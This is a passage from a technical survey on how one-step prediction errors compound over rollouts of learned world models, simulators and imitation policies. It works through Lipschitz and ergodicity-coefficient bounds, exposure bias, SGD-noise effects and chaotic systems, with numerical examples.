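For example, suppose $K_P=1.5$ and the true rule maps some pair of states one unit apart to states 1.5 units apart. A model that also has $K_Q=1.5$ can reach $\varepsilon=0.01$, and its error bound is 1.13 at step 10 and 66 at step 20. A model limited to $K_Q=1$ has $\varepsilon$ of at least 0.25, so its bound is at least 2.5 at step 10 and 5 at step 20. Limiting $K_Q$ therefore worsens the bound for a short rollout but can improve it for a long one.

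A very small constant also causes a different problem. With $K_Q=0.9$, the distance between the laws of two rollouts shrinks to at most about 0.5% of its original value after 50 steps, so the model's output barely depends on where it started. Venkatraman saw this in a model of a flickering fireplace video, whose predictions converged to the mean image. He concludes that a model near the limit of stability is preferable for many real problems.

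The right side of the U has a different cause. Once $K_Q$ exceeds $K_P$, the smaller constant is $K_P$, so loosening the limit further doesn't change the growth factor in the bound. Any further increase in the bound must come from a larger $\varepsilon$, probably because of overfitting, since a network that can be arbitrarily steep can fit the noise in a small sample. The curve-fitting test had no rollout, so its whole U comes from one-step error. In Cart Pole and Pendulum, Asadi and colleagues scored the final policy and did not report $\delta_n$, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from slower compounding and how much from better generalisation. The experiments support limiting $K_Q$ as a practical method, but they are weak evidence that the geometric sum is the reason it works.

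*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that a larger constant means a larger error. It derives the same geometric sum for models that predict the state of a network of agents and tools. The constant is a product of two main factors, the largest eigenvalue of the graph's connection matrix and the combined norm of the model's weights. Across seven graph shapes with 50 nodes each, the estimated constant ranged from 8.7 for a chain to 225 for a fully connected graph, in which every node is connected to every other. But the median error after 32 steps was $5.0\times10^{-4}$ for the chain and $1.7\times10^{-4}$ for the fully connected graph, the lowest of the seven. Part of the explanation may be that a typical model in the paper first rescales the connection matrix by the number of neighbours, which brings its largest eigenvalue to 1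 on every graph. The eigenvalue factor in the constant then overstates how much the model stretches an error.

Song and Cai nevertheless use the formula to motivate a training penalty on the norms of the weight matrices. Their method gave more stable long rollouts without losing one-step accuracy. It also adds a loss on multi-step predictions and extra weight on important nodes, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of a smaller $K$.

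Zhao, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Latent Space*, leave the constant unchanged and use the sum to derive weights for the training loss. Their world model learns from its own rollouts over several horizons, and errors at long horizons would dominate an unweighted loss. The derived weight for a prediction $h$ steps ahead is proportional to $1/\big(\sum_{i=0}^{h-1}K^i\big)^2$, which makes the bound on the weighted squared error the same at every horizon. With $K=1.1$, a prediction ten steps ahead gets 1/254 of the weight of a prediction one step ahead. In practice they use a simple exponential decay with an adjustable rate. They assume the Lipschitz condition only on inputs the model encounters, which is weaker than assuming it everywhere.

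## Where must the one-step error be small, and how does exposure bias enter the bound?

So far, $\varepsilon$ has been the largest one-step error over all states. We can't measure this maximum for a real model because it includes atmospheres that never occur and texts that nobody would write. A training loss is closer to an average over real histories. A small average can be enough to bound a rollout, but only with the right Lipschitz constant, and the two ways of applying the triangle inequality require different constants.

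### Two splits of the same error

Write $e(x)=W(P(x,\cdot),Q(x,\cdot))$ for the one-step error at a single state $x$. Its averages over the real and the generated states at step $n$ are the teacher-forced error and the own-output error:

$$\varepsilon^{\mu}_n=\int e(x)\,\mu_n(dx),\qquad \varepsilon^{\nu}_n=\int e(x)\,\nu_n(dx).$$

With $\mu_{n-1}Q$ as the intermediate law in the recursion, the new error arises at real states and the model carries the old error forward. With $\nu_{n-1}P$, the new error arises at generated states and the true system carries the old error forward. Keeping the averages instead of replacing them by a maximum gives

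$$\delta_n\le K_Q\,\delta_{n-1}+\varepsilon^{\mu}_{n-1}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \delta_n\le K_P\,\delta_{n-1}+\varepsilon^{\nu}_{n-1}.$$

Both inequalities hold at every step. *Tyche* proves the second. Venkatraman's proof for deterministic predictors is a special case of the first.

Under the first split, a low teacher-forced error is enough to bound $\delta_n$ if $Q$ is smooth enough, as measured by $K_Q$, in a region that training does not cover. For example, if $\varepsilon^{\mu}_n\le0.01$ at every step and $K_Q=0.9$, then $\delta_n$ never exceeds 0.1, however steep the true system is. The proof compares where $Q$ sends a real state and a generated one, so $Q$ has to respond smoothly between the data and the states just off the data. Fitting the real histories well does not guarantee this.

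The second split doesn't require the model to be smooth, but it does require the model to be accurate on the states it generates itself, which usually have no recorded next state for comparison. Someone who has a numerical solver for the true equations can start it from a generated state and measure how far its next state is from the model's. Text has no such solver, and $P$ itself is hard to define on garbled passages. The first split avoids this difficulty because it uses $P$ only on real histories.

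Exposure bias shows up in the second split as a separate term:

$$\delta_n\le K_P\,\delta_{n-1}+\varepsilon^{\mu}_{n-1}+\big(\varepsilon^{\nu}_{n-1}-\varepsilon^{\mu}_{n-1}\big).$$

The bracket is the extra one-step error on generated states compared with real ones. If $x$ and $y$ are a distance $d$ apart, their next-state laws are at most $K_P\,d$ apart under $P$ and at most $K_Q\,d$ apart under $Q$, so $e(x)$ and $e(y)$ differ by at most $(K_P+K_Q)\,d$. By the dual form of the Wasserstein distance, the bracket is then at most $(K_P+K_Q)\,\delta_{n-1}$. At the first step, generated and real states have the same law, so the bracket is zero. Exposure bias therefore arises only after an ordinary one-step error, and it becomes large quickly only if $K_P$ or $K_Q$ is large.

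### Two models with the same error on the data

Suppose the true rule is $x\mapsto0.5x$ and the state starts at 0, so it stays at 0. The models $x\mapsto0.01+0.5x$ and $x\mapsto0.01+2x$ both predict 0.01 from that state, so both have a teacher-forced error of 0.01 at every step.

The first model's rollout goes 0.01, 0.015, 0.0175 and approaches 0.02. The second model's goes 0.01, 0.03, 0.07, 0.15 and reaches 10.23 after ten steps. The second model has $K_Q=2$ and $K_P=0.5$, and its one-step error at a state $x\ge0$ is $0.01+1.5x$. The table shows a check of both splits on the second model.

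| Step | Actual gap | First split: $2\times$ previous gap + teacher-forced error | Second split: $0.5\times$ previous gap + own-output error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0 + 0.01 | 0 + 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.02 + 0.01 | 0.005 + 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.06 + 0.01 | 0.015 + 0.055 |
| 10 | 10.23 | 10.22 + 0.01 | 2.555 + 7.675 |

Both splits give the gap exactly, but they attribute it differently. In the first, almost all of the gap at step 10 is old error that the model has doubled. In the second, the true system halves the old error, and three quarters of the gap is new error that the model makes because its input is far from anything in the data. Whether this model failed through compounding or through exposure bias therefore depends partly on which split is used.

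The rollout error can grow large even when the true system contracts and the teacher-forced error is small. Combining $K_P=0.5$ with an error of 0.01 would give a limit of 0.02, but the actual gap at step 10 is more than 500 times that. The smaller of the two constants is safe to use only when $\varepsilon$ covers generated states as well as real ones.

More data of the same kind would hardly help to tell the models apart. If the real starting points are spread uniformly between $-0.001$ and $0.001$, the average error is still 0.01 for both models, and their mean squared errors on the first step differ by 0.75%. A validation set drawn from the same real trajectories would hardly help either.

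In a deterministic rollout, the constant matters only between the real state and the generated one, so the model does not have to be smooth everywhere. The first model never gets further than 0.02 from the data, so its behavior beyond that distance has no effect on the rollout. But the smooth region has to be at least that wide. Suppose the model has slope 0.5 only up to $x=0.015$ and slope 2 after that. Its rollout goes 0.01, 0.015, 0.0175, as before, but then 0.0225, 0.0325, 0.0525, and keeps growing. For random systems the same argument needs more care, because a few samples can land far outside the smooth region even when the average distance is small.

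### From a training loss to a one-step error

Neither split gives a way to get $e(x)$ from the training loss. For flow and diffusion generators, which turn random noise into a sample, that derivation takes several steps. The proof in *Tyche* works through them for a weather model that produces its sample in a single pass.

Fix the current weather $c$. Draw a real next state $x'$ and, independently, a noise field $z$. Join them by a straight path $z_s=(1-s)\,x'+s\,z$, which is the real state at $s=0$ and pure noise at $s=1$. The network $u$ learns the average velocity from $z_s$ back to the clean end of the path, so its estimate of the clean state from the point $z_s$ is

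$$g(s)=z_s-s\,u(z_s,s,c).$$

The estimate $g$ equals $x'$ at $s=0$ and the model's sample, $z-u(z,1,c)$, at $s=1$. Its derivative along the path is $-\rho(s)$, where the residual $\rho(s)$ is the same kind of mismatch that the training loss squares and averages. Integrating this derivative from 0 to 1 shows that the distance between the model's sample and the real next state is at most $\int_0^1\|\rho(s)\|\,ds$.

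Drawing the sample and the real state together is a coupling of $Q(c,\cdot)$ and $P(c,\cdot)$. Writing $R(c)$ for the average of the integral, this means $e(c)\le R(c)$. The second split then gives

$$\delta_n\le\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}K_P^{\,n-1-j}\int R(c)\,\nu_j(dc).$$

The right-hand side can be large even when the training loss is low. The loss averages over all pairs of starting and finishing noise levels, while $R$ uses only paths that finish at the clean end, so a network could be inaccurate on those paths and still have a low average loss. The loss also averages over real weather, while the bound depends on the error on generated weather.

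The residual also stays positive for a perfect model, because $z$ and $x'$ are independent, so the coupling pairs each real outcome with an unrelated sample. If a one-dimensional next state is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, two independent draws are $1.13\sigma$ apart on average, so $R$ cannot fall below that even for a perfect model. With $K_P=1$, the bound after sixty steps is then at least about $68\sigma$, although the true $\delta_{60}$ is zero. This makes the bound nearly useless as a certificate for a system with much real randomness, and the proof is more useful for showing which quantities matter.

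It also requires the Lipschitz condition on $P$ to hold on the states the rollout visits as well as on real states, so the physics must respond moderately to slightly unphysical atmospheres. If the same residual is put into the first split instead, $R$ is averaged over real weather, where training data exist, and the smoothness condition applies to the network, where a developer can at least examine it. Because the sampler is a single pass, $K_Q$ is at most the Lipschitz constant of $u$ in its weather input.

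Like *Tyche*, Armegioiu averages the one-step error over the simulator's own rollout, in work on learned fluid simulators with a memory. This error splits into the error of the stored memory and the error of the generator given a correct memory. Armegioiu assumes that each step of the true solver multiplies the distance between any two distributions by at most a known factor, but concedes that shocks can make this factor large for a short time.

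For turbulent flow, *Statistical Error Bounds for Generative Solvers of Chaotic PDEs* (Armegioiu, 2026) divides the one-step error in $W_2$ by scale. A model on a finite grid can represent only features above some size. If each flow is paired with a copy that lacks the finer features, the root-mean-square distance between the two is the size of the fine part. The triangle inequality then bounds the error by the sum of three terms: the mismatch on the scales the grid resolves, the fine part of the true flow and the fine part of the generated one. If the generated flow has no fine part, the error is at least the size of the true flow's fine part, however low the training loss.

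The paper then avoids the worst-case constant by using an average of the local strain as the growth rate. The strain is how fast the flow stretches neighbouring fluid, and the average gives more weight to places where the real and generated flows differ more. Suppose the strain is 10 in 1% of the domain and 0.1 elsewhere, and the difference between the flows is spread evenly. The weighted average is about 0.2, so over one unit of time the bound allows the difference to grow by a factor of 1.2. The worst-case rate of 10 would allow a factor of 22,000. This improvement disappears if the difference is concentrated in the 1%.

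To control the fine part, this approach needs a limit on how much the velocity varies over short distances, in generated flows as well as true ones. Armegioiu treats such limits as something to enforce during training or check on samples, and does not derive them from a low loss.

### Equal one-step errors in trained simulators

Armegioiu's comparison of simulators with and without memory offers some evidence that trained networks can behave like the artificial two-model example. On a benchmark in which a shock wave hits the interface between two fluids, the two versions had nearly the same one-step error from real inputs. For the shortest time step, it was 0.079 of the size of the true solution with memory and 0.078 without. After twenty steps on their own output, the errors were 0.71 with memory and 1.25 without.

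The difference may not be exposure bias. A one-step test from a single real state may give a memory little history to use, so the versions could differ on long real histories too. The results also vary a lot. After ten steps of the same length, the errors on this benchmark were 1.69 and 1.72, larger than after twenty steps, which is odd if error simply accumulates. On a second benchmark, the twenty-step errors were 1.52 and 1.60.

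### Noise from gradient steps

A cleaner experiment compares a model with itself slightly later in training. Neural networks usually learn from small random batches of data, so each update moves the weights partly in a random direction. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (Block, Foster and colleagues, 2023) studies how this noise affects a model that runs in a loop.

They used behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to copy an expert's actions from recordings. The loss compares the network's action with the expert's in states the expert visited, so it is a teacher-forced error. In the rollout, the network controls a simulated body for 1,000 steps, and the score is the total reward. In the notation used here, $P$ is the simulator with the expert in control and $Q$ is the same simulator with the network in control, so the whole one-step error comes from the action.

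The five tasks were standard ones from the physics simulator MuJoCo, in which a body such as a two-legged walker has to move forward. Block and colleagues made imitation as easy as they could. The expert and the simulator were deterministic, and the imitators included networks of the same type as the expert. They trained on 900 of 1,000 expert recordings, each 1,000 steps long, and scored each saved network from the same 20 starting positions.

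On the Walker2d task, the reward could change by more than 50% of its maximum within a short run of consecutive updates, while the loss varied by less than 1% of its range. The swings persisted with unlimited fresh expert data, with networks of different sizes and types, and with standard methods against overfitting such as dropout. Smaller learning rates and larger batches, which both reduce the noise, helped, but they made training slower or required more computation.

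The most effective remedy was to keep a running average of the weights, move it a small fraction of the way towards the new weights after each update, and use the average when running the model. The table gives the range of reward over the middle half of training, with the expert's mean reward scaled to 1. Each figure is the median of three training runs.

| Task and network | One-step loss at the end, with or without averaging | Range of reward without averaging | Range with averaging |
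|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, feedforward | 0.016 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Walker2d, Transformer | 0.013 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Hopper, feedforward | 0.018 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| HalfCheetah, feedforward | 0.011 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Ant, feedforward | 0.052 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Humanoid, feedforward | 0.020 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

On Walker2d, averaging cut the swings by a factor of five or six and left the final loss the same to three decimals. We would expect this from the first split if neighbouring networks fit the expert's states equally well but respond differently just off them. On Humanoid there was no problem for averaging to fix, and on HalfCheetah the imitators never came near the expert's performance and averaging changed little.

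The swings also mattered less at the end of training than in the middle, because the noise fades as the learning rate falls to zero. The last saved Walker2d networks matched the expert with or without averaging. With a constant learning rate and 500 recordings, the Transformer's final reward was 0.60 without averaging and 0.97 with it. But averaging also lowered the loss, from 0.033 to 0.022, so the improvement did not come only from steadier behaviour outside the training data.

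Block and colleagues prove that in some linear systems, a tiny change in the controller barely affects the loss but lowers the reward by an amount that grows exponentially with the horizon. Suppose that at each step a deviation $x$ stays the same under the expert, but becomes $1.01x$ under one imitator and $0.99x$ under another. Both imitators have a one-step error of $0.01|x|$. After 1,000 steps, the first has enlarged the deviation about 21,000 times and the second has shrunk it by a factor of about 23,000. Block and colleagues suggest that noisy updates keep moving the network back and forth between these two kinds of imitator.

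In their own simulations, however, simple linear systems near the edge of stability did not produce the swings, but a system with a cliff did. A cliff is a threshold past which the reward drops suddenly, as it does when a walker falls over. Their simplified model has a single weight. With a constant learning rate, the weight keeps jittering around its best value, and the expected loss is proportional to the learning rate. The averaged weight jitters much less. If the raw weight jitters past the cliff while the averaged weight stays short of it, their rewards differ greatly, even though both losses are small.

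The cliff makes it hard to tell which constant is responsible. A body about to overbalance is sensitive to small errors whoever controls it, so $K_P$ may be as large as $K_Q$. Block and colleagues measured neither constant. Daniel Pfrommer, whom they thank for independent checks, found mild swings for a simulated quadcopter, which has smooth physics, and stronger swings for diffusion models that imitate an expert on a pushing task. That pattern fits the idea that sudden changes in the physics are a large part of the cause.

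Block and colleagues also looked for the effect in language models. They trained a Transformer with 270 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic stories, and had successive versions complete the same story openings. Each version always chose the most likely next token, so any difference came from the weights, not sampling. In three stretches of 100 updates each, from early to late in training, a single update changed the completion for 89%, 77% and 53% of the openings on average, while the validation loss hardly moved. With averaged weights, the figures were 4.9%, 2.3% and 1.1%.

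These percentages are less alarming than they look, because a completion counts as changed if even one token differs. With 200 tokens per completion, a chance of about 0.4% per token of switching to another path would give 53%. The changed stories may also be just as good, but the researchers did not systematically score their quality. The percentages for averaged weights are low partly because one update moves an average very little. Averaging did measurably improve one-step prediction. The best TinyStories model had a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) of 2.21 with averaging and 2.31 without.

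## When does the error stop growing?

The recursion $\delta_n\le K\,\delta_{n-1}+\varepsilon$ levels off only if every step shrinks distances. But many systems stretch small differences for a few steps and still reach the same long-run distribution from any starting state. The *perturbation theory of Markov chains* covers this case. A Markov chain is a process whose next state depends only on the current one, as in a rollout of $P$ or $Q$. Statisticians use the theory to find how much their results change when they replace an exact sampling algorithm with a faster, approximate one. Replacing $P$ with a learned $Q$ raises the same question.

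### Forgetting over several steps

Write $P^n$ for $n$ steps of the true rule taken together. Its *ergodicity coefficient* is

$$\tau(P^n)=\sup_{x\ne y}\frac{W\big(P^n(x,\cdot),P^n(y,\cdot)\big)}{d(x,y)} .$$

For $n=1$, $\tau(P^n)$ is the Lipschitz constant $K_P$. For larger $n$, it measures how much of a difference between two starting states can remain in the distributions $n$ steps later. Since $\tau(P^{m+n})\le\tau(P^m)\,\tau(P^n)$, the coefficient $\tau(P^n)$ is at most $K_P^n$, but it can be far smaller. If it is below 1 for some $n$, the effect of the starting state eventually dies out. For example, if $\tau(P^{10})=0.5$, the coefficient is at most 0.25 after 20 steps and 0.125 after 30, even if a single step can triple a distance.

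Rudolf and Schweizer (2015), in *Perturbation theory for Markov chains via Wasserstein distance*, assume that there are constants $C$ and $\rho<1$ with $\tau(P^n)\le C\rho^n$ for every $n$. If the one-step error is at most $\varepsilon$ at every state, they prove that

$$\delta_n\;\le\;C\Big(\rho^n\delta_0+\frac{1-\rho^n}{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon\Big).$$

When both rollouts start from the same distribution, the error never exceeds $C\varepsilon/(1-\rho)$, however long they run. With $C=1$, this bound is the geometric sum for a contracting system. With $C=4$, $\rho=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the bound is 0.04, even though a single step may stretch a distance by a factor of 3.6.

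The proof rests on an identity. For a shared start,

$$\nu_n-\mu_n=\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\nu_i\,(Q-P)\,P^{\,n-1-i}.$$

The identity replaces exact steps with learned ones one at a time, as in the earlier proof for constants that vary from step to step, but it starts from the beginning of the rollout. Each term compares two rollouts that follow the model for the first $i$ steps and the true rule for the last $n-1-i$ steps. They differ only in the step between, where one uses the model and the other uses the true rule.

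At the step where two neighbouring rollouts differ, both rules receive the same input law $\nu_i$, so their outputs are at most $\varepsilon^\nu_i$ apart, the own-output error at step $i$. The remaining true steps multiply that distance by at most $\tau(P^{n-1-i})$. Therefore

$$\delta_n\;\le\;\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\tau(P^{\,n-1-i})\,\varepsilon^\nu_i .$$

The recursion multiplies together the most that each step could amplify the error. This analysis instead treats the remaining steps as one block, so later steps that shrink the error can offset earlier steps that amplified it.

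Rudolf, Smith and Quiroz (2024), in *Perturbations of Markov Chains*, point out that the two kernels can swap roles. If the model is the one that forgets, the sum contains $\tau(Q^{\,n-1-i})$ and the teacher-forced error. They also show, in total variation, that an accurate model of a forgetful system is itself forgetful. Suppose one true step brings the distributions from any two states to within $1-\alpha$ of each other, and the model's one-step distribution is always within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. Then one model step brings them to within $1-\alpha+2\varepsilon$, which is 0.92 when $\alpha=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$.

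### When the one-step error has no maximum

On an unbounded space, $\varepsilon$ is often infinite even for a good model. Rudolf and Schweizer use the first-order autoregressive process $X_n=\alpha X_{n-1}+Z_n$, where the $Z_n$ are independent random noise. Suppose the true coefficient is 0.9, the model uses 0.91 with the same noise, and the noise is nonnegative with mean 1. From a state $x$, the two next-state distributions are shifted copies of each other, $0.01|x|$ apart. That distance has no upper limit, so the theorem with a uniform $\varepsilon$ gives no finite bound, even though the process rarely reaches very large $x$.

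The remedy is to let the permitted error grow with the distance from the usual states. Choose a function $V\ge1$ that is large at unusual states, and check that a model step pulls it back on average:

$$\int V(y)\,Q(x,dy)\;\le\;a\,V(x)+L,\qquad a<1 .$$

Such a $V$ is a *Lyapunov function*. If the average of $V$ over the model's states is $v$ at one step, it is at most $av+L$ at the next. The average therefore never exceeds $\kappa$, the larger of its starting value and $L/(1-a)$. Let $\gamma$ be the largest value of $e(x)/V(x)$, where $e(x)$ is the one-step error at $x$. The own-output error is then at most $\gamma\kappa$ at every step, so $\gamma\kappa$ replaces $\varepsilon$ in the theorem.

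For the autoregressive model, take $V(x)=1+|x|$. The average of $V$ after a model step is at most $1+0.91|x|+1$, which equals $0.91\,V(x)+1.09$. So $a=0.91$, $L=1.09$ and $L/(1-a)=12.11$. The one-step error $0.01|x|$ is at most $0.01\,V(x)$, so $\gamma=0.01$. Two copies of the true process that receive the same noise move closer by a factor of 0.9 per step, which gives $C=1$ and $\rho=0.9$. If the process starts near its usual states, the error at every horizon is at most

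$$\frac{0.01\times12.11}{1-0.9}=1.21 .$$

The long-run mean of the true process solves $m=0.9m+1$, so it is 10. The model's long-run mean is $1/0.09=11.11$. Since $f(x)=x$ is 1-Lipschitz, the dual form implies that the distance between the long-run distributions is at least 1.11. The upper bound is within 9% of that. The distance is exactly 1.11, because the model's state is never below the true one when both receive the same noise.

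The starting point affects the bound through $\kappa$. If both processes start at 1,000, the theorem bounds the error at 100. The actual error rises to about 41 at step 10 and then falls towards 1.11.

A Lyapunov function also helps when a model is badly wrong in a rare region. Suppose the one-step error is 10 inside the region and zero outside, and the model enters the region with probability at most 0.001 from any state. With $C=1$ and $\rho=0.9$, the uniform bound is 100 because it uses the largest one-step error. A $V$ that is very large inside the region and 1 elsewhere lowers the bound to 0.1, because the own-output error is at most $0.001\times10=0.01$. Rudolf and Schweizer work out a similar case for a sampling algorithm that goes wrong only in a small set of states.

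In both cases the condition on $V$ applies to the model's own rollout, so it directly limits exposure bias. It rules out the model $x\mapsto0.01+2x$ from the two-model example, because that model's state diverges from the data and $1+|x|$ roughly doubles with each step.

### A chain that doubles every difference

The state $x$ is a point on a circle of circumference 1, numbered from 0 to 1 with the two ends joined. Each step doubles $x$, adds noise $Z$ drawn uniformly from an interval of length 1/8, and drops the whole part. Doubling $x$ doubles the distance between neighbouring points, and the noise has the same distribution for both, so $K_P=2$. The one-step recursion gives $\delta_n\le(2^n-1)\,\varepsilon$.

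Iyer, Lu and Nolen (2023), in *Using Bernoulli maps to accelerate mixing of a random walk on the torus*, write the state after $n$ steps as

$$X_n=2^nX_0+\sum_{k=1}^{n}2^{\,n-k}Z_k\pmod 1 .$$

For $n=4$ the noise terms are $8Z_1+4Z_2+2Z_3+Z_4$. Since $Z_1$ is uniform over an eighth of the circle, $8Z_1$ is uniform over the whole of it. Adding anything independent to a uniform point on a circle leaves it uniform. After four steps, then, the law is uniform whatever the start, and $\tau(P^n)=0$ for every $n\ge4$. For blocks of 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps, the coefficients are at most 1, 2, 4 and 8, so

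$$\delta_n\;\le\;(1+2+4+8)\,\varepsilon=15\,\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every }n .$$

With $\varepsilon=0.001$, the error never exceeds 0.015. The one-step bound passes 0.5, the largest distance between any two points on the circle, at step 9 and is over 1,000 at step 20.

The stretching that makes the one-step bound useless also reduces the chain's dependence on its earlier states, because it spreads a little noise over the whole circle. Iyer and colleagues compare how long a chain takes to get close to its long-run distribution with and without stretching. For noise of size $s$, a plain random walk takes on the order of $1/s^2$ steps, while a chain that alternates doubling with noise takes on the order of $|\ln s|$. With noise of width 1/1024, the doubling chain is uniform after 11 steps, while a plain walk needs roughly a million.

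The guarantee gets weaker as the noise decreases. The constant is roughly two divided by the width, so at width 1/1024 it is 2,047 instead of 15.

Measuring the error in total variation also avoids the exploding bound. Michel (2025), in *Wasserstein error bounds for aggregations of continuous-time Markov chains*, approximates large chains by smaller ones and finds that his Wasserstein bounds grow exponentially on examples that stretch distances. This cannot happen in total variation, because no step of a Markov chain can increase that distance. In the doubling chain, the total variation coefficients are at most 1 for blocks of 0 to 3 steps and zero afterwards, so the constant is 4 instead of 15. But the one-step error is larger in total variation. A model that adds a constant offset of 0.001 has a one-step error of 0.001 in Wasserstein distance and 0.008 in total variation, so the limits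 are 0.015 in Wasserstein distance and 0.032 in total variation.

### What the assumption demands

Rudolf and colleagues summarise bounds of this kind as the error per step multiplied by the time the chain needs to get close to its long-run distribution. *Second-order perturbation bounds for Gibbs samplers under strong spatial mixing* (2026) describes the classical results in the same way. If the chain converges slowly, even a tiny error per step can matter.

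A system with two regimes that leaves either one with probability 0.001 per step spends half its time in each in the long run. A model that leaves the first regime with probability 0.002 and is otherwise exact spends two thirds of its time in the second. If the distance between the regimes is 1, the model's one-step error is $\varepsilon=0.001$ and its long-run error is 0.17. The theorem, with $\rho=0.998$, guarantees only that the long-run error is at most 0.5. Rudolf and colleagues warn that the method can give poor estimates for slowly mixing systems like this one, and that it cannot easily account for one-step errors that cancel.

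Models that read a long history need the constant $C$ even when they are stable. *Ergodicity bounds in the sliced Wasserstein distance for Schur stable autoregressive processes* (Barrera, da Costa and Högele, 2025) studies processes in which each value depends on the last $p$ values. It treats those $p$ values as the state, so each step computes a new value and shifts the others along. For $Y_t=0.5\,Y_{t-1}+0.3\,Y_{t-2}+Z_t$, we can measure the distance between two states by adding the differences in both values. If two copies differ by 1 in the latest value only, after one step their new values differ by 0.5 and their older values still differ by 1. The distance has grown from 1 to 1.5 only because the state still includes the old difference.

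The coefficient is 1.05 after two steps, 0.98 after three and 0.80 after four, and then falls by about 15% per step. All the coefficients sum to 10, so the error never exceeds $10\,\varepsilon$, whereas the one-step bound at $K=1.5$ is about $6{,}600\,\varepsilon$ at step 20. Barrera and colleagues describe how to construct a distance in which any stable process of this type contracts at every step. Here, a weight of 0.352 on the older value is enough and gives a factor of 0.852 per step.

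A useful bound is much harder to get for text. If any two different context windows count as one unit apart, two windows of $m$ tokens that differ only in the newest token stay one unit apart until that token drops out, $m$ steps later. The coefficient therefore stays at 1 for the first $m-1$ steps for any model, and the sum of the coefficients is at least $m$. With a window of 100,000 tokens, the theorem is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below one in 100,000.

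Zekri and colleagues prove that the prompt's influence on generated text eventually fades away. Each entry of the $n$-step transition matrix is within $(1-2\eta)^{\lfloor n/m\rfloor-1}$ of its long-run value, where $\eta$ is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to any other in $m$ steps. But $\eta$ is at most one divided by the number of possible windows, which is less than $10^{-9600}$ for GPT-3. The bound therefore stays so close to 1 that it is uninformative for any text that anyone could generate.

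Forgetting could be much faster than this worst case, depending on how the model samples. Zekri and colleagues varied the *temperature*, a setting that makes sampling more random as it increases, in their toy model with two tokens and a window of three. The chain reached its long-run distribution after 30 steps at temperature 2 and after 300 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.2, it had still not done so after a million steps.

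Forgetting is also often unwanted. If a user asks a video generator for a red car, the car should still be red 500 frames later. A true rule that preserves the colour keeps $\tau(P^n)$ from falling to zero, and a model that lost the colour would satisfy the theorem's assumption but fail at its task. The error bound levels off because the output no longer depends on the input, so the bound is most useful for quantities the model doesn't need to preserve.

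Few papers on learned generators check the assumption. *RoboAlign-R1* (2026), on video models for robots, assumes a contraction factor below 1 to get a plateau, and presents the argument as an illustration, not a prediction of its experimental results. A developer could partly test for forgetting by running many rollouts from each of two different states and comparing the distributions at step $n$. Comparing individual paths would mislead. In the doubling chain, the distance between two rollouts with the same noise keeps doubling until it wraps around the circle, although their distributions are identical from step 4. The test would also cover only the pairs of states tried, while $\tau$ is the worst case over all pairs.

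### Systems without noise

A deterministic rule sends each state to a single point, so $\tau(P^n)$ is the Lipschitz constant of the rule applied $n$ times. This constant falls to zero only if all trajectories converge to one resting state. Doubling without noise has $\tau(P^n)=2^n$, so the theorem does not apply to it or to chaotic systems in general, such as idealised turbulence and weather.

Ah-Weng and Coveney (2026), in *On the statistical reliability of chaotic simulations at reduced precision*, ran the doubling map without noise in binary arithmetic at 24 levels of precision. Doubling a binary fraction moves its digits one place to the left, which a computer does exactly, so the one-step error is zero at every state the computer can represent. But a stored number has finitely many digits, and repeated shifts eventually leave only zeros. After 149 steps, every starting state had reached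 0 at every precision. The exact map keeps a uniform distribution uniform, and the Wasserstein distance on the interval between that distribution and a point mass at 0 is 0.5. The only error was in rounding the starting state, but when the effect of the starting state never fades, even that error can grow without limit.

*Ergodic Sensitivity Analysis of One-Dimensional Chaotic Maps* (2020) suggests wrapping around at $1-10^{-6}$ instead of 1. The rule is then slightly wrong, but the simulated trajectory no longer gets stuck at 0.

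Random rounding, in which the computer rounds up or down by chance, is a more general remedy. For two other maps, which multiply by 1.618 and by 4/3, it kept an effective 2% to 3.1% of the computer's states in use after 1,000 steps at 24 and 11 bits of precision, compared with less than 0.1% for ordinary rounding. But random rounding adds no noise where the arithmetic is exact, so it made no difference to the doubling map. At low precision, the map $x\mapsto4x(1-x)$ still got trapped at 0 and 3/4, which it maps exactly to themselves.

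Small one-step errors can add up to a large error even when the true system is not chaotic. *Linear Response for dynamical systems with additive noise* (Galatolo and Giulietti, 2017) gives the identity map, which leaves every state where it is, as an example of a system whose long-run behaviour is not stable under small changes. If a model replaces it with $x\mapsto0.999x$ on the interval from 0 to 1, the one-step error is at most 0.001, but from a start at 1, the error is 0.63 after 1,000 steps and approaches 1. Galatolo and Giulietti prove that if independent noise is added at every step and the original noisy system forgets its start, its long-run distribution responds smoothly to small changes in the map, with almost no conditions on the map itself.

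A model that samples its output does not automatically have enough noise for its error to stop growing. *Latent Generative Solvers for Generalizable Long-Term Physics Simulation* (2026) gives conditions under which the error of a learned physics simulator stays bounded at every horizon, and notes that a generative predictor does not necessarily meet them. The simulator's ten-step error fell as the training noise increased over the range tested, but the experiment did not measure the contraction factor that the bound needs.

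## What can a learned simulator of a chaotic system still get right?

In a chaotic system, two nearly identical states move apart exponentially until they differ as much as two states picked at random. Even a model that reproduces the true dynamics perfectly will diverge from the real trajectory if its starting state is slightly wrong. A rising error curve in turbulence or weather is therefore weak evidence against a model, and it is often more useful to compare the distribution of states the model generates with that of the real system.

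### How long a forecast follows the real path

While an error is small, it grows like $e^{\lambda t}$. The rate $\lambda$ is the *Lyapunov exponent*, $1/\lambda$ is the *Lyapunov time*, and the error doubles every $T_2=\ln 2/\lambda$. A forecast that starts with error $e_0$ reaches a tolerance $e$ after

$$t=T_2\,\log_2(e/e_0).$$

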